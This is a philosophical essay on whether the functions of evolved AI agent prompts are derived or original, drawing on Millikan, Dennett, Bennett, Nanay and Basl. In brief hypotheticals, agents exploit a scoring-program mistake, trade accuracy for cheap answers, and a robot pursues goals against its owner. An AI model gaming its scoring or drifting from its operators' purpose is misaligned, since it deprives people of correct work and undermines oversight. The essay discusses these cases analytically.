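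Most AI agents, like the first zipper, start out with functions that come from their designers' intentions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a language model has a proper function in Millikan's sense because its designers intended it to produce true sentences relevant to people's questions. Likewise, if an operator adds "Check every sum twice" to a system prompt, the line's function from the first day is to prevent errors.

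A line written by a language model is harder to classify. In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, the model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the payment rules, and nobody asked it to save tokens. So when it first wrote an instruction to be silent, nobody's intention gave that instruction the function of saving tokens. But if training gave the model the function of writing instructions that help agents answer well, its new lines may have inherited that function. The silence instruction would then have been failing at its inherited function when it began to acquire the function of saving tokens.

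### Four meanings of "derived"

Millikan's term is easy to misunderstand, because a derived purpose sounds like one that really belongs to somebody else. The chameleon's brown colour has a derived function in Millikan's sense, yet nobody intended it and it benefits the chameleon. In the wider debate about intrinsic and derived purposes, calling a purpose derived can mean any of four things:

- **Outside cause:** something other than the thing itself brought the purpose about.
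- **Intended content:** someone's intention determines what the purpose is.
- **Reassignment:** present users can change the purpose by changing their minds.
- **Service:** the purpose serves someone else's ends.

A purpose can be derived in one of these ways and not in another. The ways are easy to confuse because a thermostat setting of twenty degrees, for example, is derived in all of them.

A fox's thick fur has the function of keeping it warm because cold winters killed foxes with thinner fur. The function's cause lies outside the fox, but nobody intended the function or can reassign it, and it serves the fox.

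Sea otters normally learn what to eat from their mothers. Suppose a keeper teaches an orphaned otter to collect sea urchins so that it can feed itself in the wild. The keeper's intention determines what the habit is for. But once the otter is free, it has no user who could give the habit a new purpose, and the habit serves the otter's own ends.

A runner who decides to run each kilometre in five minutes has set her own standard, which she can change whenever she likes. Her intention determines its content, and she is not serving anyone else's ends, though Dennett would add that evolution gave her the capacity to set the standard.

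Millikan accepts that the proper function of collies' herding behaviour is to help shepherds herd sheep. But shepherds who just bred from their best dogs may not have intended to produce any particular behaviour. A family that keeps a collie as a pet can't change the function of its herding behaviour by wanting a companion instead.

These meanings are related. Users reassign a purpose by intending something new, so if a purpose can be reassigned, someone's intention determines what it is. But someone's intention can also determine a purpose that can't be reassigned, as in the otter example.

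An operator's purpose for an agent is usually derived in all four ways. The operator can decide tomorrow that the agent is for drafting letters, and from then on a good letter counts as a success. The function of "Silence is mandatory" in the token market has an outside cause, the payment rule and the bankruptcies that followed, but nobody's intention determined its content. Deciding that agents should be talkative would not change why the instruction is there. The instruction may serve whoever pays for the tokens, but it would have the same function if nobody cared about the cost.

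An outside cause therefore doesn't show that a function belongs to an outside maker or user. The warmth of the fox's fur also has an outside cause, and it is a standard example of an intrinsic purpose.

### A correct answer or a short one

Suppose an operator deploys agents to answer sums correctly, but pays them as in the token market. After many rounds, the prompts still in use descend from prompts that saved tokens. A customer asks for 48 × 37, and an agent immediately replies "1766", when the correct answer is 1776. The agent has failed to do what the operator deployed it for, but its prompt has saved tokens, which is the effect it was copied for.

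The prompt has the function of saving tokens, but it also has the function of answering sums, because the operator uses it to get correct answers. Assigning the first function to the prompt and the second to the agent therefore doesn't avoid the conflict. There are three main views about what follows.

**Both functions hold.** Millikan takes this view of language. People keep using declarative sentences partly because these sentences often enough give hearers true beliefs, so producing true beliefs is their function. When a liar uses one to produce a false belief, the liar's intention gives that utterance a second, conflicting function. Conflicts also arise within one person. *Varieties of Meaning*, Raiskums's (2005) review of Millikan's book of the same title, recounts the example of someone trying not to blink, whose conscious purpose conflicts with the purpose of the blink reflex. Millikan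 considers both purposes real because she thinks both originate in some form of selection.

On this view, if we say that the agent is malfunctioning, we have to say which standard it fails. An operator who learns only that the agent is broken may look for a damaged prompt, when the prompt is doing what selection shaped it to do.

One could object that this view uses one word for two different things, a selected effect and an intended one. Roloff reports a similar complaint from Capraru, who thinks Millikan's theory defines direct and derived functions but no single kind that includes both. In *Teleological functional explanations*, Capraru proposes a single definition for functions that come from evolution and from human intention. Roloff answers that all proper functions involve a history of selection. If so, the operator's standard depends on how the human capacity to form intentions evolved,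 and the other standard depends on how the prompts evolved. Someone who rejects that account of intentions can still apply both standards to the agent, but has to accept that they come from different kinds of source.

**The designer's function has priority.** Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, describes accounts on which an artifact is whatever its original author intended it to be. On such an account, these are agents for answering sums, and saving tokens is at most something they also do. This fits the way customers think, since someone who paid for a correct answer won't be satisfied with a wrong one because it is short.

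The original author of an evolved prompt is less clear. The operator may have written the first version, but fifty rounds of rewriting may have replaced every sentence. The operator's present intention is a better basis for priority, since the operator is still deploying the agents to answer sums. But it has priority only for certain questions. We can use it to judge whether the agents are doing their job, but not to explain why their answers are so short or to predict which prompts will spread next.

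**The selected function replaces the designer's over time.** Eaton gives several examples of things whose function changed while they stayed much the same. Breeders originally selected Basset Hounds for long ears because the ears helped trap scent when the dogs hunted small game. In the United States, breeders now maintain the ears mainly because people find them cute. The cigarette-lighter socket in a car has become mainly a power outlet for portable devices.

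In these examples, the people who maintain the trait no longer want what their predecessors wanted. Our operator still wants correct answers and renews that purpose with every agent deployed. Fifty or even five hundred rounds of selection for brevity would not remove it. The selected function would displace the designed one if the operator gave up on accuracy and kept the agents only because they were cheap, or abandoned them while they continued to earn their own computing.

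The most plausible view is therefore that the prompts have both functions as long as the operator's purpose and the selection for brevity both continue. This view also allows one function to displace the other when either the purpose or the selection ends. The argument for giving priority to the designer is about which failure matters to the people who use the agents. They can reasonably care more about accuracy without denying that the prompts have the function of saving tokens.

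### The designer who builds only the arena

So far, the operator has had a purpose for each agent. Now suppose a designer only builds the arena in which agents compete, supplying the computers and the rules, and neither writes nor chooses any agents. The designer could not describe any agent that will evolve there. One might still argue that everything in the arena gets its purpose from the designer.

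The best basis for this argument is Millikan's own definition. An item has a derived proper function if it is produced by a device that has that function and normally performs it by producing such items. Suppose the designer built the arena to supply customers with cheap, correct answers, and the arena does this by producing agents. The agents should then inherit that function, just as the chameleon's brown colour inherits the function of hiding the chameleon.

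An obvious reply is that someone can intend a process without intending its products. Someone who makes a hide scraper from flint also produces chips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that archaeologists may find a discarded chip as important as the scraper, but the toolmaker need not have meant the chip for anything. Similarly, the founders of a stock exchange intend companies to trade there, but that does not determine what each company is for.

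As it stands, the reply overlooks that a designer can intend a result without foreseeing the form it will take. The chameleon's color-changing mechanism can give a function to a pattern that has never existed before. Likewise, a designer may want agents to have whatever habits make answers cheap. If silence turns out to be such a habit, it fits that intention even though the designer never thought of it. Both the designer's intention and selection would then give silence the function of saving money.

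The functions that agents derive from an arena depend on the arena's purpose and how it achieves that purpose. If the purpose is to supply correct answers, an agent that wins by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program may still have the function of answering correctly, even though it fails to perform it. Roloff defends a similar claim about addictive drugs, which trigger the brain's reward signal without the usual experience of reward. Roloff argues that the nerve connections these drugs strengthen still have derived functions because the process is close enough to the one that evolved. Neither Millikan nor Roloff specifies how close the process must be, so an arena that has changed a great deal since its designer left would be a borderline case.

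Agents in a research arena get much less of their function from a designer. The researchers who built the Kempner worlds wanted to see what would evolve. The simulated agents helped them find out, so at most the agents have the derived function of informing the researchers. The agents' long trips between food and water got their function from selection alone, since the researchers would have learned something whether or not such trips evolved.

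Some evolved traits also work against the purpose of the arena. Suppose agents in the market for correct answers start copying their rivals' replies, mistakes included, to save computing. If these agents spread because copying saves computing, then that is the function of copying. The designer's intention may give the agents the function of answering correctly, which they often fail to perform, but it doesn't give copying the function of saving computing in a way that makes answers less accurate.

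Even where the arena's purpose does pass to the agents, it adds to the functions that selection produced rather than replacing them. Suppose we discovered that someone had put the first bacteria on Earth to see what they would become. Our bodies might then also have the function of satisfying that person's curiosity, but the function of our hearts would still be to pump blood.

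## Dennett's argument that human purposes are derived too

Dennett thinks that human purposes are derived even if nobody put the first bacteria on Earth. He was replying to philosophers such as John Searle, who hold that machines get their purposes only from people. Searle was mainly concerned with intentionality, which means being about something, as a thought may be about Paris. In his view, human thoughts have it originally, or intrinsically, while sentences, maps and computer programs have it only because people make and use them. The usual reply is that a machine's intentionality could be as original as a person's, but Dennett argued that a person's is derived too, as Nanay (2006) points out in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*.

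The argument rests on two stories that Dennett published in 1987 in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* and retold in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995).

### The coin detector in Panama

An American soft-drink machine contains a device that detects quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the device enters a physical state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. A metal slug of the right size and weight also puts the device into state Q, and we call that a mistake.

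Now someone installs the device in Panama. American mints used the same stock for US quarters and for the quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984, so the device cannot tell the two coins apart. It still goes into the same state for the same objects, but it now makes a mistake when it accepts a US quarter, rather than when it accepts a quarter-balboa as it did in the United States.

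Dennett agrees with Millikan that the change depends on whether someone selected the device for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, not on anything inside it. If its new owners did, it is right the first time it accepts one. If it reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance has no meaning. But if people there come to rely on it, it can still acquire the new function without anyone having decided on it.

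Dennett extends the story to frogs. Zookeepers move some endangered frogs to a place without flies and launch food pellets past them. The frogs catch the pellets and breed, and their descendants never see a fly. If the frogs that detect pellets best leave the most offspring, the frogs are soon being selected for detecting pellets. A brain state that used to be about flies is then about pellets, though Dennett thinks it is a mistake to ask exactly when it changed.

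Dennett's last case is a person who is moved in her sleep to a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to another species. She wakes, sees one and thinks, "A horse!" She is wrong only if her concept covered just the species, not anything that looks like a horse. Dennett holds that if nothing in her past settled which of these it covered, the question has no answer. He concludes that human thoughts get their content from their functions, just as the states of frogs and coin detectors do, and that this content is just as derived.

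In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) objects to this use of the coin detector. He distinguishes two reasons for denying that intentionality is intrinsic. The first is that what an animal believes depends on how it relates to its surroundings as well as on what is inside it. The second is that an animal must get its intentionality from something else that has it, or nearly has it. Bennett accepts only the first. The coin detector supports it, since we can't tell what state Q is about by examining the device. But it doesn't follow that a person's thoughts get their content from some other party, as the device's states get theirs from its owners.

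Bennett also points out that what evolution selected is a fact about an animal's origins, whereas the owners' present wishes are not facts about the device's origins. Dennett's own account makes the two cases more alike, because it makes the device's function depend on why its new owners selected it. But an owner can still give the device a new function in an afternoon, while in the frog zoo a new function takes generations of selection.

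Finally, Bennett thinks the device is too simple to matter, because if we couldn't say which of its states were errors, we could just stop talking about errors in vending machines. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), Dennett replied that he had chosen a very simple device so that nobody would dispute what to say about it. Anyone who thinks that human thoughts get their content in some other way must then say which feature of the complicated cases makes the difference.

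### The robot and its sleeping owner

The robot story is about a much more complicated machine. Suppose you want to be alive in 2401, and the only way is to have your body frozen in a capsule that will need power and protection for more than four hundred years. You can't count on your descendants to look after it, and if you put it in a fixed building, someone may decide to run a road through the site. So you have engineers house the capsule in a giant robot that can find its own energy and move out of danger.

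Other people have the same idea, and their robots compete with yours. Your robot has to decide which of them to trust and when to cooperate. Since you can't foresee what it will face, it also has to set its own subsidiary goals, some of which may take a century to pursue. Some of these goals may work against you. Another robot might even persuade yours to give up its mission for a different cause.

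On Searle's view, the robot still has only derived intentionality, and you are the source of it, however far the robot strays. Dennett calls this "client centrism" and argues that anyone who accepts it must accept the same about people. He borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea that organisms are survival machines that carry genes into the future. Like you in your capsule, genes cannot see danger or make plans. If the robot's intentionality is merely derived because the robot exists to preserve you, then yours is merely derived because you exist to preserve your genes.

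Anyone who finds that conclusion unacceptable can instead accept, as Dennett recommends, that a sufficiently sophisticated robot has real intentionality. He still thinks our intentionality is derived from our genes, so for him "derived" does not mean "unreal". A robot could find meaning in its world as real as the meaning we find in ours.

### From what states are about to what things are for

These stories concern what states are about, which is different from function, since a heart has a function but isn't about anything. Dennett holds that what a state is about depends on its function. State Q is about quarters because the device is for detecting quarters. If the device's function comes from outside it, then what state Q is about also comes from outside.

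The claim about where functions come from is enough to apply the argument to the functions of hearts, or of lines in a system prompt. A person's aims are purposes too, but they are also about something. Wanting to visit Paris, for example, is about Paris. Applying the argument to aims therefore also requires the claim that what a state is about depends on its function.

Bennett rejects that claim. People explained behaviour by beliefs and desires for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution. Suppose an animal snaps at flies and sometimes at bits of bark that the wind blows past. If it catches flies in other ways too, but ignores every other chance to eat bark, we have a reason to think it wants flies and mistakes the bark for them, even if we know nothing about its ancestors. Bennett does think evolution can help justify predictions. To predict that an animal will find food in some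 new way, we need a reason to think its various ways of getting food are more than a coincidence, and either evolution or learning can provide one. If he is right, Dennett's argument may hold for the function of the heart but not for everything a person wants.

Put in terms of purposes, the argument runs as follows:

1. The robot's purposes are derived from its owner's.
2. We stand to our genes as the robot stands to its owner.
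3. So our purposes are derived in the same way as the robot's.
4. So there is no underived kind of purpose that we have and machines lack.

The third step follows only if our relation to our genes includes whatever makes the robot's purposes derived. The fourth also assumes that we have no other source of purposes. Dennett defends that assumption in *Kinds of Minds* with the example of a shopping list. A written list is about milk only because of its writer's intentions. He argues that a list the writer keeps in memory is likewise about milk because of its role in what she is doing. Her brain has states with such roles, on his account, because evolution designed it. He thinks this leaves nothing for intrinsic intentionality to explain.

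### When two readings are equally good

Dennett also claims in the 1987 essay that when the evidence supports two readings of a function equally well, there is no fact of the matter about which is right, since evolution left no text that we could consult.

In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990), Dennett argues that a maker's plans would not settle the question either. The Antikythera mechanism is a set of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck. Scholars concluded that it modelled the motions of the planets on the grounds that it would have done this well. Dennett treats the inventor of a device as just another user of it. If someone uses an obsolete mainframe computer to moor a boat, its designers' intentions are only of historical interest. He suggests that we can make more reliable claims about functions if we ignore the designers' records, the fossil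 record and what people say about their own intentions.

This advice is difficult to combine with a theory on which history determines function. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2000), Millikan answers that "indeterminate evidence for history is not indeterminate history". If nobody had been able to work out what the Antikythera mechanism was for, its makers would still have made it for something. She accepts that some functions really are indeterminate, but thinks such cases are limited. For example, a trait may be a compromise because the climate alternated between ice ages and warm periods that favoured different forms. The same could happen in a market that charged agents for tokens in some rounds and fined them for errors in others. A line telling agents to write out only the main steps might survive as a compromise, and it would be arbitrary to call either brevity or accuracy its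 one function.

Dennett's argument that human purposes are derived does not depend on their being indeterminate. Bennett notices that Dennett writes as though a purpose's being derived could make it indeterminate, and says he doesn't know what justifies the inference. A thermostat set to twenty degrees has a derived purpose that is definite, and a vague wish is vague wherever it came from. We can therefore agree with Dennett that human purposes are derived and with Millikan that most of them are definite.

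The claim does help against someone who thinks that human meanings, unlike those of machines, are always definite. Dennett imagines that the Siamese once had a word for cats but had only seen Siamese cats. When they met other kinds, nothing in their earlier use of the word need have settled whether it applied to these cats too.

### Whether the robot's purposes are all its owner's

The first premise is true when you enter the capsule but less clearly true three hundred years later. Dennett describes a simpler robot that pushes a trolley around a supermarket and consults a note telling it to buy half a gallon of milk if that costs less than two quarts, and otherwise two quarts. If engineers gave the robot this rule, the purpose behind it is theirs. But they may only have made the robot sensitive to costs and left it to work out rules from experience. Dennett argues that the more of this work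 the robot does, the better its claim to be the author of what its notes mean.

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that an artifact could acquire original intentionality but could not have it when it was created. Dennett objects that such properties emerge gradually, so we shouldn't expect to find a threshold. He also thinks it odd that shaping by the present environment should give an artifact original intentionality while shaping by past environments does not, even if both produce identical structures.

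On the selected-effects theory, two identical structures can have different functions because their histories differ. But the theory doesn't support Dretske's restriction to an individual's own history, because ancestors' histories count too. In any case, a weaker first premise doesn't help Searle, because if the robot acquires purposes that are not its owner's, then a machine has the kind of purpose that Searle reserves for people.

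### Whether natural selection has purposes to pass on

The second premise compares genes to someone who wants to wake up in 2401. But genes don't want anything, and natural selection isn't trying to preserve them. Searle went further and denied that hearts have functions at all, apart from our interest in them. A heart has various effects, and when we call one its function, we are picking out an effect we value. On this view, natural selection has no purposes to pass on to us, so ours can't be derived from it.

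Dennett replies that if Searle were right, aeroplane wings would really be for flying but eagles' wings would not. A biologist who called eagles' wings adaptations for flying would be no closer to the truth than one who called them display racks for feathers. This overstates what Searle has to accept. He can agree that eagles with better wings left more offspring because they flew better, and that displaying feathers made no difference. In Sober's terms, he can accept that there was selection for flying. He denies only that this causal fact sets a standard that a wing can fail to meet. This denial has a serious drawback, because biologists do say that organs malfunction, but it doesn't commit him to treating the two biologists' statements as equally true.

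Dennett's other reply is that a trait can have reasons nobody has ever thought of. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest because they contain rivals for food, although, as Dennett says, the chick has no idea of this. He calls such a reason a "free-floating" rationale. Selection "appreciates" these reasons only in the sense that it lets the better designs prosper.

In his 1993 reply, Dennett also argues that engineers and natural selection differ only in degree. Some engineers are brilliant, while others are creatures of habit who adopt whatever solution occurs to them. This is true, but even an unimaginative engineer has some idea of what a machine is supposed to do before it exists, whereas natural selection, as Dennett accepts, has no foresight. So the difference between good and bad engineers gives us no reason to think that genes have intentions like those of the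 robot's owner.

Millikan accepts the functions but rejects the comparison between natural selection and a mind. She argues that nature represents its purposes only in the heads of some of its creatures, and that nothing in natural selection resembles belief or inference. Dennett had argued that without the language of reasons we would miss patterns that let us predict and explain. Millikan agrees that we would miss them if we stopped talking about functions, but thinks that crediting nature with beliefs adds nothing. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, likewise finds that Mother Nature's "beliefs" are redundant, since she simply does what she "desires".

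If Millikan is right, selected functions are real and mostly definite even though nobody intended them. Dennett is then right that our purposes come from evolution, but our case differs from the robot's in an important way. The robot got its purpose from an owner who already had that purpose, whereas we have our organs and abilities because of some of the effects our ancestors' genes had.

### Whether selection explains anyone's traits

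If human intentionality is derived from natural selection, then selection must at least help to explain it. Nanay questions whether selection can do so. Sober and Neander had a long dispute over whether selection can explain why an organism has its traits.

Sober calls selection a negative force, which eliminates organisms but does not create them. On his view, Benji the tiger has stripes because of mutation and inheritance, not because unstriped tigers died.

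Neander accepts this for a single round of sorting, but argues that cumulative selection, in which each round builds on earlier ones, does help to explain an individual's traits, because selection can affect which new variants are likely to arise. Suppose a population has 100 prompts, and a second useful line works only in prompts that already contain a first one. The rewriter adds the second line once in every thousand copyings, and each prompt is copied once per round. If only one prompt has the first line, the chance that a prompt will get both lines within ten rounds is about 1 per cent. If selection has already spread the first line to all 100 prompts, the chance is about 63 per cent. Without the earlier selection, there would probably have been no prompt with both lines, even though Sober could still say that any particular prompt has both because of what its parent contained and how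 the rewriter changed it.

The philosopher David Hull defined selection as repeated cycles of copying and interaction with the environment. On that definition, mutation is part of selection, so it makes no sense to credit mutation instead of selection. Nanay thinks settling the dispute by definition would be too easy, because Sober and Neander both use "selection" for the sorting alone. He considers Neander's side rather shaky and concludes that Dennett needs a very controversial claim.

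As Nanay acknowledges, Dennett only has to explain why intentionality is present in the human population, not why you or I have it. The selected-effects theory depends on an even weaker claim, that selection explains what my heart is for. That could be true even if only mutation and inheritance explained why my heart has four chambers.

### Whether my heart is of the type that was selected

Nanay's other criticism applies to functions directly. He argues that calling something derived must mean more than that an outside event helped to explain it. His shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it that morning, but nobody would call its colour derived. A programmer's design, by contrast, is sufficient to explain why a computer has the function of doing a certain calculation. Nanay asks whether selection is similarly sufficient to explain the function of a heart or a mind.

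If someone designs a corkscrew to open bottles, that very corkscrew has the function of opening bottles. If a factory produces corkscrews of that type, each of them has the function because the type does. With hearts, the selection happened to my ancestors' hearts and not to mine. Mine gets a function from it only if it belongs to the same type as theirs. Nanay considers three ways of sorting traits into types and rejects all of them:

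- **By function.** We could say that hearts are the organs whose function is to pump blood. But we wanted to use the type to explain the function, so we can't also use the function to define the type.
- **By form.** Hearts vary too much. A fish's heart has one auricle and an amphibian's has two, while crocodiles, birds and mammals also have two separate ventricles. A malformed heart may not look like any of these, and it is still a heart.
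- **By descent.** We could say that two traits belong to one type if the genes behind them are copies of the same genes. But an eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian are related in this way, and one is a wing and the other a leg.

Nanay argues that counting only recent copies doesn't solve the problem, because we can't say what "recent" means without referring to functions. The eagle's eye and the ancient amphibian's eye do seem to belong to one type, although their common ancestry is as old as that of the two animals' forelimbs. The only difference is that selection kept favouring eyes for seeing but stopped favouring the eagle's forelimbs for walking. So we would be sorting traits by what selection favoured them for, which is their function. Nanay concludes that the intentionality of computers is derived in a sense that ours is not.

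Millikan's approach can avoid the circularity by treating the wing and the foreleg as members of one family of forelimbs, whose members have had different functions at different times. We then ask which effects of forelimbs recently helped the eagle's ancestors survive and breed. Griffiths defines "recently" by the time a useless trait would take to begin degenerating. This measure doesn't mention what the trait is for, so we can apply it equally to eyes and forelimbs. On this test, the function of the eagle's forelimb is flying and that of its eye is seeing. We can call the limb a wing after we have found out what it does, so the explanation doesn't depend on the name.

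The charge is more serious for Neander, who holds that most biological categories can be defined only by function. If it succeeded against every version of the theory, we could not explain the function of a human heart by the selection of earlier hearts and would have to look for another explanation. That still would not show that human purposes are intrinsic.

### Prompts with recorded parents

Recorded prompt lineages largely avoid the problem of types. In the arithmetic markets of Pilgrim and colleagues, the software picked a parent for every new prompt, so every new prompt had a definite parent on record. We can see that one prompt descends from another without knowing what it is for, and we don't have to infer its ancestry from its form, as biologists often must with bones.

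Records also help with the problem of the eagle's wing. Suppose the instruction "Answer in one line" first spread because customers read the answers on small screens, and the market later began to charge for tokens. The instruction has the same ancestry throughout, but its function may have changed. With a record of each round, we can check which agents survived after the new charge began and whether the instruction still affected survival.

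This solution works less well for single sentences. Suppose a parent prompt contains the sentences "You are a silent calculator" and "Give only the final number", and the rewriter turns them into "Output digits and nothing else". It is unclear which sentence the new one is a copy of. Matching it to whichever sentence has the same effect on the agent would not be circular, because a present effect is not a selected function. But a garbled sentence that had lost the effect would then no longer belong to the type, so we could not say that it was malfunctioning.

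It is safer to match sentences by tracing how each one changed from round to round, and to treat the whole prompt as the unit when the rewriter has mixed sentences together. We can then say that a prompt inherited the function of saving tokens, even if we can't say which of its sentences did. This difficulty is ordinary in tracing descent and gives no reason to think that prompts lack selected functions.

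### Which kind of derivation we share with machines

Dennett's conclusion that no underived kind of purpose remains depends on which of the four senses of "derived" he means. His two stories illustrate different senses. The coin detector is mainly an example of reassignment, because its new owners can change what counts as a mistake. The robot, whose sleeping owner can't reassign anything, is an example of intended content and service.

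| Sense of "derived" | The robot's original purposes | Functions that humans got from evolution | Functions that agents got from undesigned selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended content | Yes | No | No |
| Reassignment | Only while the owner is awake | No | No |
| Service | Yes | Only if genes can have ends | Sometimes |

If "derived" means having an outside cause, the purposes of people and machines are both derived. Nobody chose to have a heart that pumps or a brain that can form intentions, and the explanation of both goes back to events before we were born. If an original purpose could not have such a history, humans would have none, and it would be no criticism of machines to say that they have none either.

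Human and artifact purposes still differ if "derived" means that someone's intention determined the content. The engineers meant the robot to keep its owner alive, but no one meant our hearts to pump. Dennett replies that selection has reasons of its own, but the difference remains because nobody had those reasons. A second difference is that the coin detector's owners can turn it into a detector of something else by deciding to use it differently, whereas our genes cannot decide that our eyes are now for something other than seeing.

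It is less clear that we serve our genes as the robot serves its owner. The owner wants to survive, but genes don't want anything. Our bodies serve them only in the loose sense that genes spread if the bodies that carry them survive and breed. A person can also knowingly pursue aims that do nothing for her genes, as she does if she decides not to have children. Dennett agrees, and thinks that a robot could similarly come to pursue aims other than its original mission.

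Dennett, describing the view of Searle and his followers, compares derived intentionality to a loan from our minds. The comparison fits only some senses of "derived". If all intentionality were borrowed, some first lender would need intentionality that was not borrowed. Dennett denies this. He argues that one derived purpose can come from another, in a chain that goes back to processes too crude to have purposes in the full sense. This is a plausible account of how purposes arose. But if the chain began with something that had no intentions, its first purposes were not derived from anyone's intentions. Dennett's account of evolution therefore leaves human purposes underived in the sense that best fits the comparison with a loan.

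### An evolved agent and a designed one

Suppose two agents run on the same model with the same system prompt, which includes the line "Silence is mandatory", and give the same short answers. An operator wrote the first agent's prompt to save tokens. The second agent's prompt evolved in a token market where nobody intended agents to be silent. We could not tell the agents apart by looking inside them, just as we could not tell a coin detector made for Panama from one imported from the United States.

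We could not always tell this from their design either. Dennett imagines asking biologists from Mars which of four animals breeders had shaped: a cheetah, a barn swallow, a Pekingese and a laying hen. The hen's neglect of her eggs might reveal that she was bred. But the swallow might be mistaken for a pet because it likes to nest in buildings, and the cheetah has features that breeders have encouraged in greyhounds. Dennett reports that every biologist he asked agreed that artificial selection leaves no sure marks, so we would have to look at the records for the two agents.

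The records would show a real difference between the two lines. The operator intended the designed line's function and can use the line for something else tomorrow. The evolved line has the function of saving tokens because agents with earlier versions of it stayed solvent. No one can change that by deciding to, so in this respect the evolved line is more like a heart than a coin detector.

This is a reply to anyone who thinks that evolution made human purposes original but could not do the same for a machine's. If human purposes are original because they descend from mindless selection and nobody intended them, then the functions of the agents' traits are original in the same sense, provided nobody intended those traits either. If descent from selection instead makes human purposes derived, the agents' functions are derived too, but no more so than ours. Either way, being software does not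 by itself put the agents in a worse position.

One might object that people built the computers, trained the model and set up the market, whereas nobody set up the Earth. This difference matters when human wishes helped determine which traits spread. If an operator kept the silent agents because the operator wanted silence, this is not undesigned selection. But if silence would have spread whatever anyone wanted, the builders were only an outside cause, and human purposes have outside causes too.

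The comparison must also be between similar things. A line that saves tokens is comparable to a heart that pumps blood, not to a person's plan to visit Paris. If an agent makes plans, we should compare those with human plans and ask how the agent became able to make them. For an agent built on a language model, much of that ability will come from its training rather than from the market.

The words in its prompt have a third history, which is their use by English speakers. "Silence" is about silence because of that use, and the evolved prompt would mean the same if it had never saved a token. So the line's meaning comes from people, just as Searle describes, but its function of saving tokens does not.

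## Whether a selected function is a norm for the agent itself

The line "Silence is mandatory" can have the function of saving tokens even though nobody meant it to. It doesn't follow that an agent with this line in its prompt has a standard of its own to meet, or that going bankrupt is bad for it. We have to keep three claims apart:

- a trait of the agent has a function,
- the agent itself is subject to a norm, and
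- some things are good or bad for the agent.

Suppose one of a woman's kidneys stops filtering and the other makes up for it, so that she never notices. The first kidney has malfunctioned, but she hasn't failed at anything and may be no worse off. If both kidneys stop, that is very bad for her, though not for the kidneys. A part's function sets a standard for the part. We need a further argument to derive a standard for the whole, and another to derive what is good for the whole.

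### From functions to interests

Environmental ethicists have discussed these arguments at length because some of them, the biocentrists, hold that trees and fungi have a good of their own even though they feel nothing. Moosavi's *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests* sets out the usual reasoning, which is that an organism's parts have functions, so the organism has ends, and so things can be good or bad for it. For example, a tree's roots are for absorbing water, so watering the tree is good for it.

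The philosopher John Basl, sometimes writing with Ronald Sandler, has developed this reasoning furthest, and he bases it on past selection. Moosavi reports his definitions for organisms that feel nothing:

- An organism has E as an end if and only if there was selection for E among individual organisms in the population it descends from.
- Something is good for the organism if and only if it promotes one of the organism's ends, and bad for it if and only if it frustrates one.

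Basl requires selection among individual organisms, and so does not have to show that a whole organism has the ends of its parts. Whole agents also competed in the token market, so if we apply Basl's account to agents, saving tokens is an end of the agent, and whatever helps the agent save tokens is good for it. This is probably consistent with Basl's view, because Basl allows in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology* that designers can create ends by setting up a process that mimics natural selection, and mentions computer simulations.

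Moosavi doubts both steps. The first moves from what caused a trait to persist to what the organism is aiming at, and it isn't obvious why the cause should count as an aim. The second leaves out the question of who benefits. An exercise routine may be for making someone fitter, but when it succeeds, the person benefits and the routine doesn't. Likewise, we can agree that the silence instruction is for saving tokens and still ask whether the saving benefits the agent, its operator or nobody.

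### Basl and Sandler on borrowed ends

To avoid granting interests to knives and engines, many biocentrists have argued that an artifact's ends are merely derived from ours. Basl and Sandler answer that no sense of "derived" excludes artifacts without also excluding organisms. Moosavi describes the two senses they consider. An end may be derived because the thing exists to serve someone else's purposes, or because we can't explain the end without mentioning someone else's intentions.

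Against the first, they point out that breaking a sheep's legs would harm it even if we had bred it for our use. Against the second, they observe that a person's ambitions are still her own even if she has them partly because of what her parents wanted. They also appeal to synthetic organisms, which biologists design and build. Sune Holm imagined one called Arto, made only to sustain itself and reproduce. Holm thought that Arto would have an interest in its membrane continuing to work as a filter. Basl agrees, although Arto has no ancestors and a designer gave its membrane its function.

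These examples show that a designer's involvement doesn't rule out interests. They are weaker evidence that selection produces interests, because the sheep, the person and Arto all maintain themselves, unlike a knife. Someone could accept everything Basl and Sandler say about the sheep and still attribute its interests to self-maintenance.

Moosavi proposes a third sense of "derived", in which a function is derived if it depends on human ends. A car can carry people, make noise and pollute the air, but only carrying people is its function, because that is what people want from it. A lion would still have ends if there were no people. The silence instruction's function doesn't depend on what people want either, but Moosavi doesn't accept that past selection is enough for an end, so the token market's agents don't have ends of their own just because they evolved.

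### Why Basl denies moral standing to all of them

In his 2019 book, Basl concludes that we owe nothing directly to weeds. Dunnington's review of the book, *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, presents the argument as a dilemma for biocentrists. If selection doesn't give weeds a welfare, nothing else does, and biocentrism has no basis. If selection does give them a welfare, it also gives one to corkscrews and computers, and hardly anyone thinks that corkscrews have direct moral status. Basl accepts that all of them have a welfare and infers that having a welfare isn't enough for moral status.

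Basl supports the claim about artifacts with a thought experiment in which the last woman on Earth decides whether to destroy her machines before she dies. She seems to have no duty to spare them. Moosavi replies that this could be because the machines' interests don't matter or because they have no interests. Dunnington adds that biocentrists could base moral status on something other than welfare.

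*Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* distinguishes "teleo interests", the kind at stake here, from psychological interests. A psychological interest requires the capacity for attitudes, so a being that had the sensation we call pain but could not mind it would have no psychological interest in avoiding it. The article argues that present machines lack this capacity, or at least that we have no evidence of what their attitudes are, and that their teleo interests make no practical difference to what we should do.

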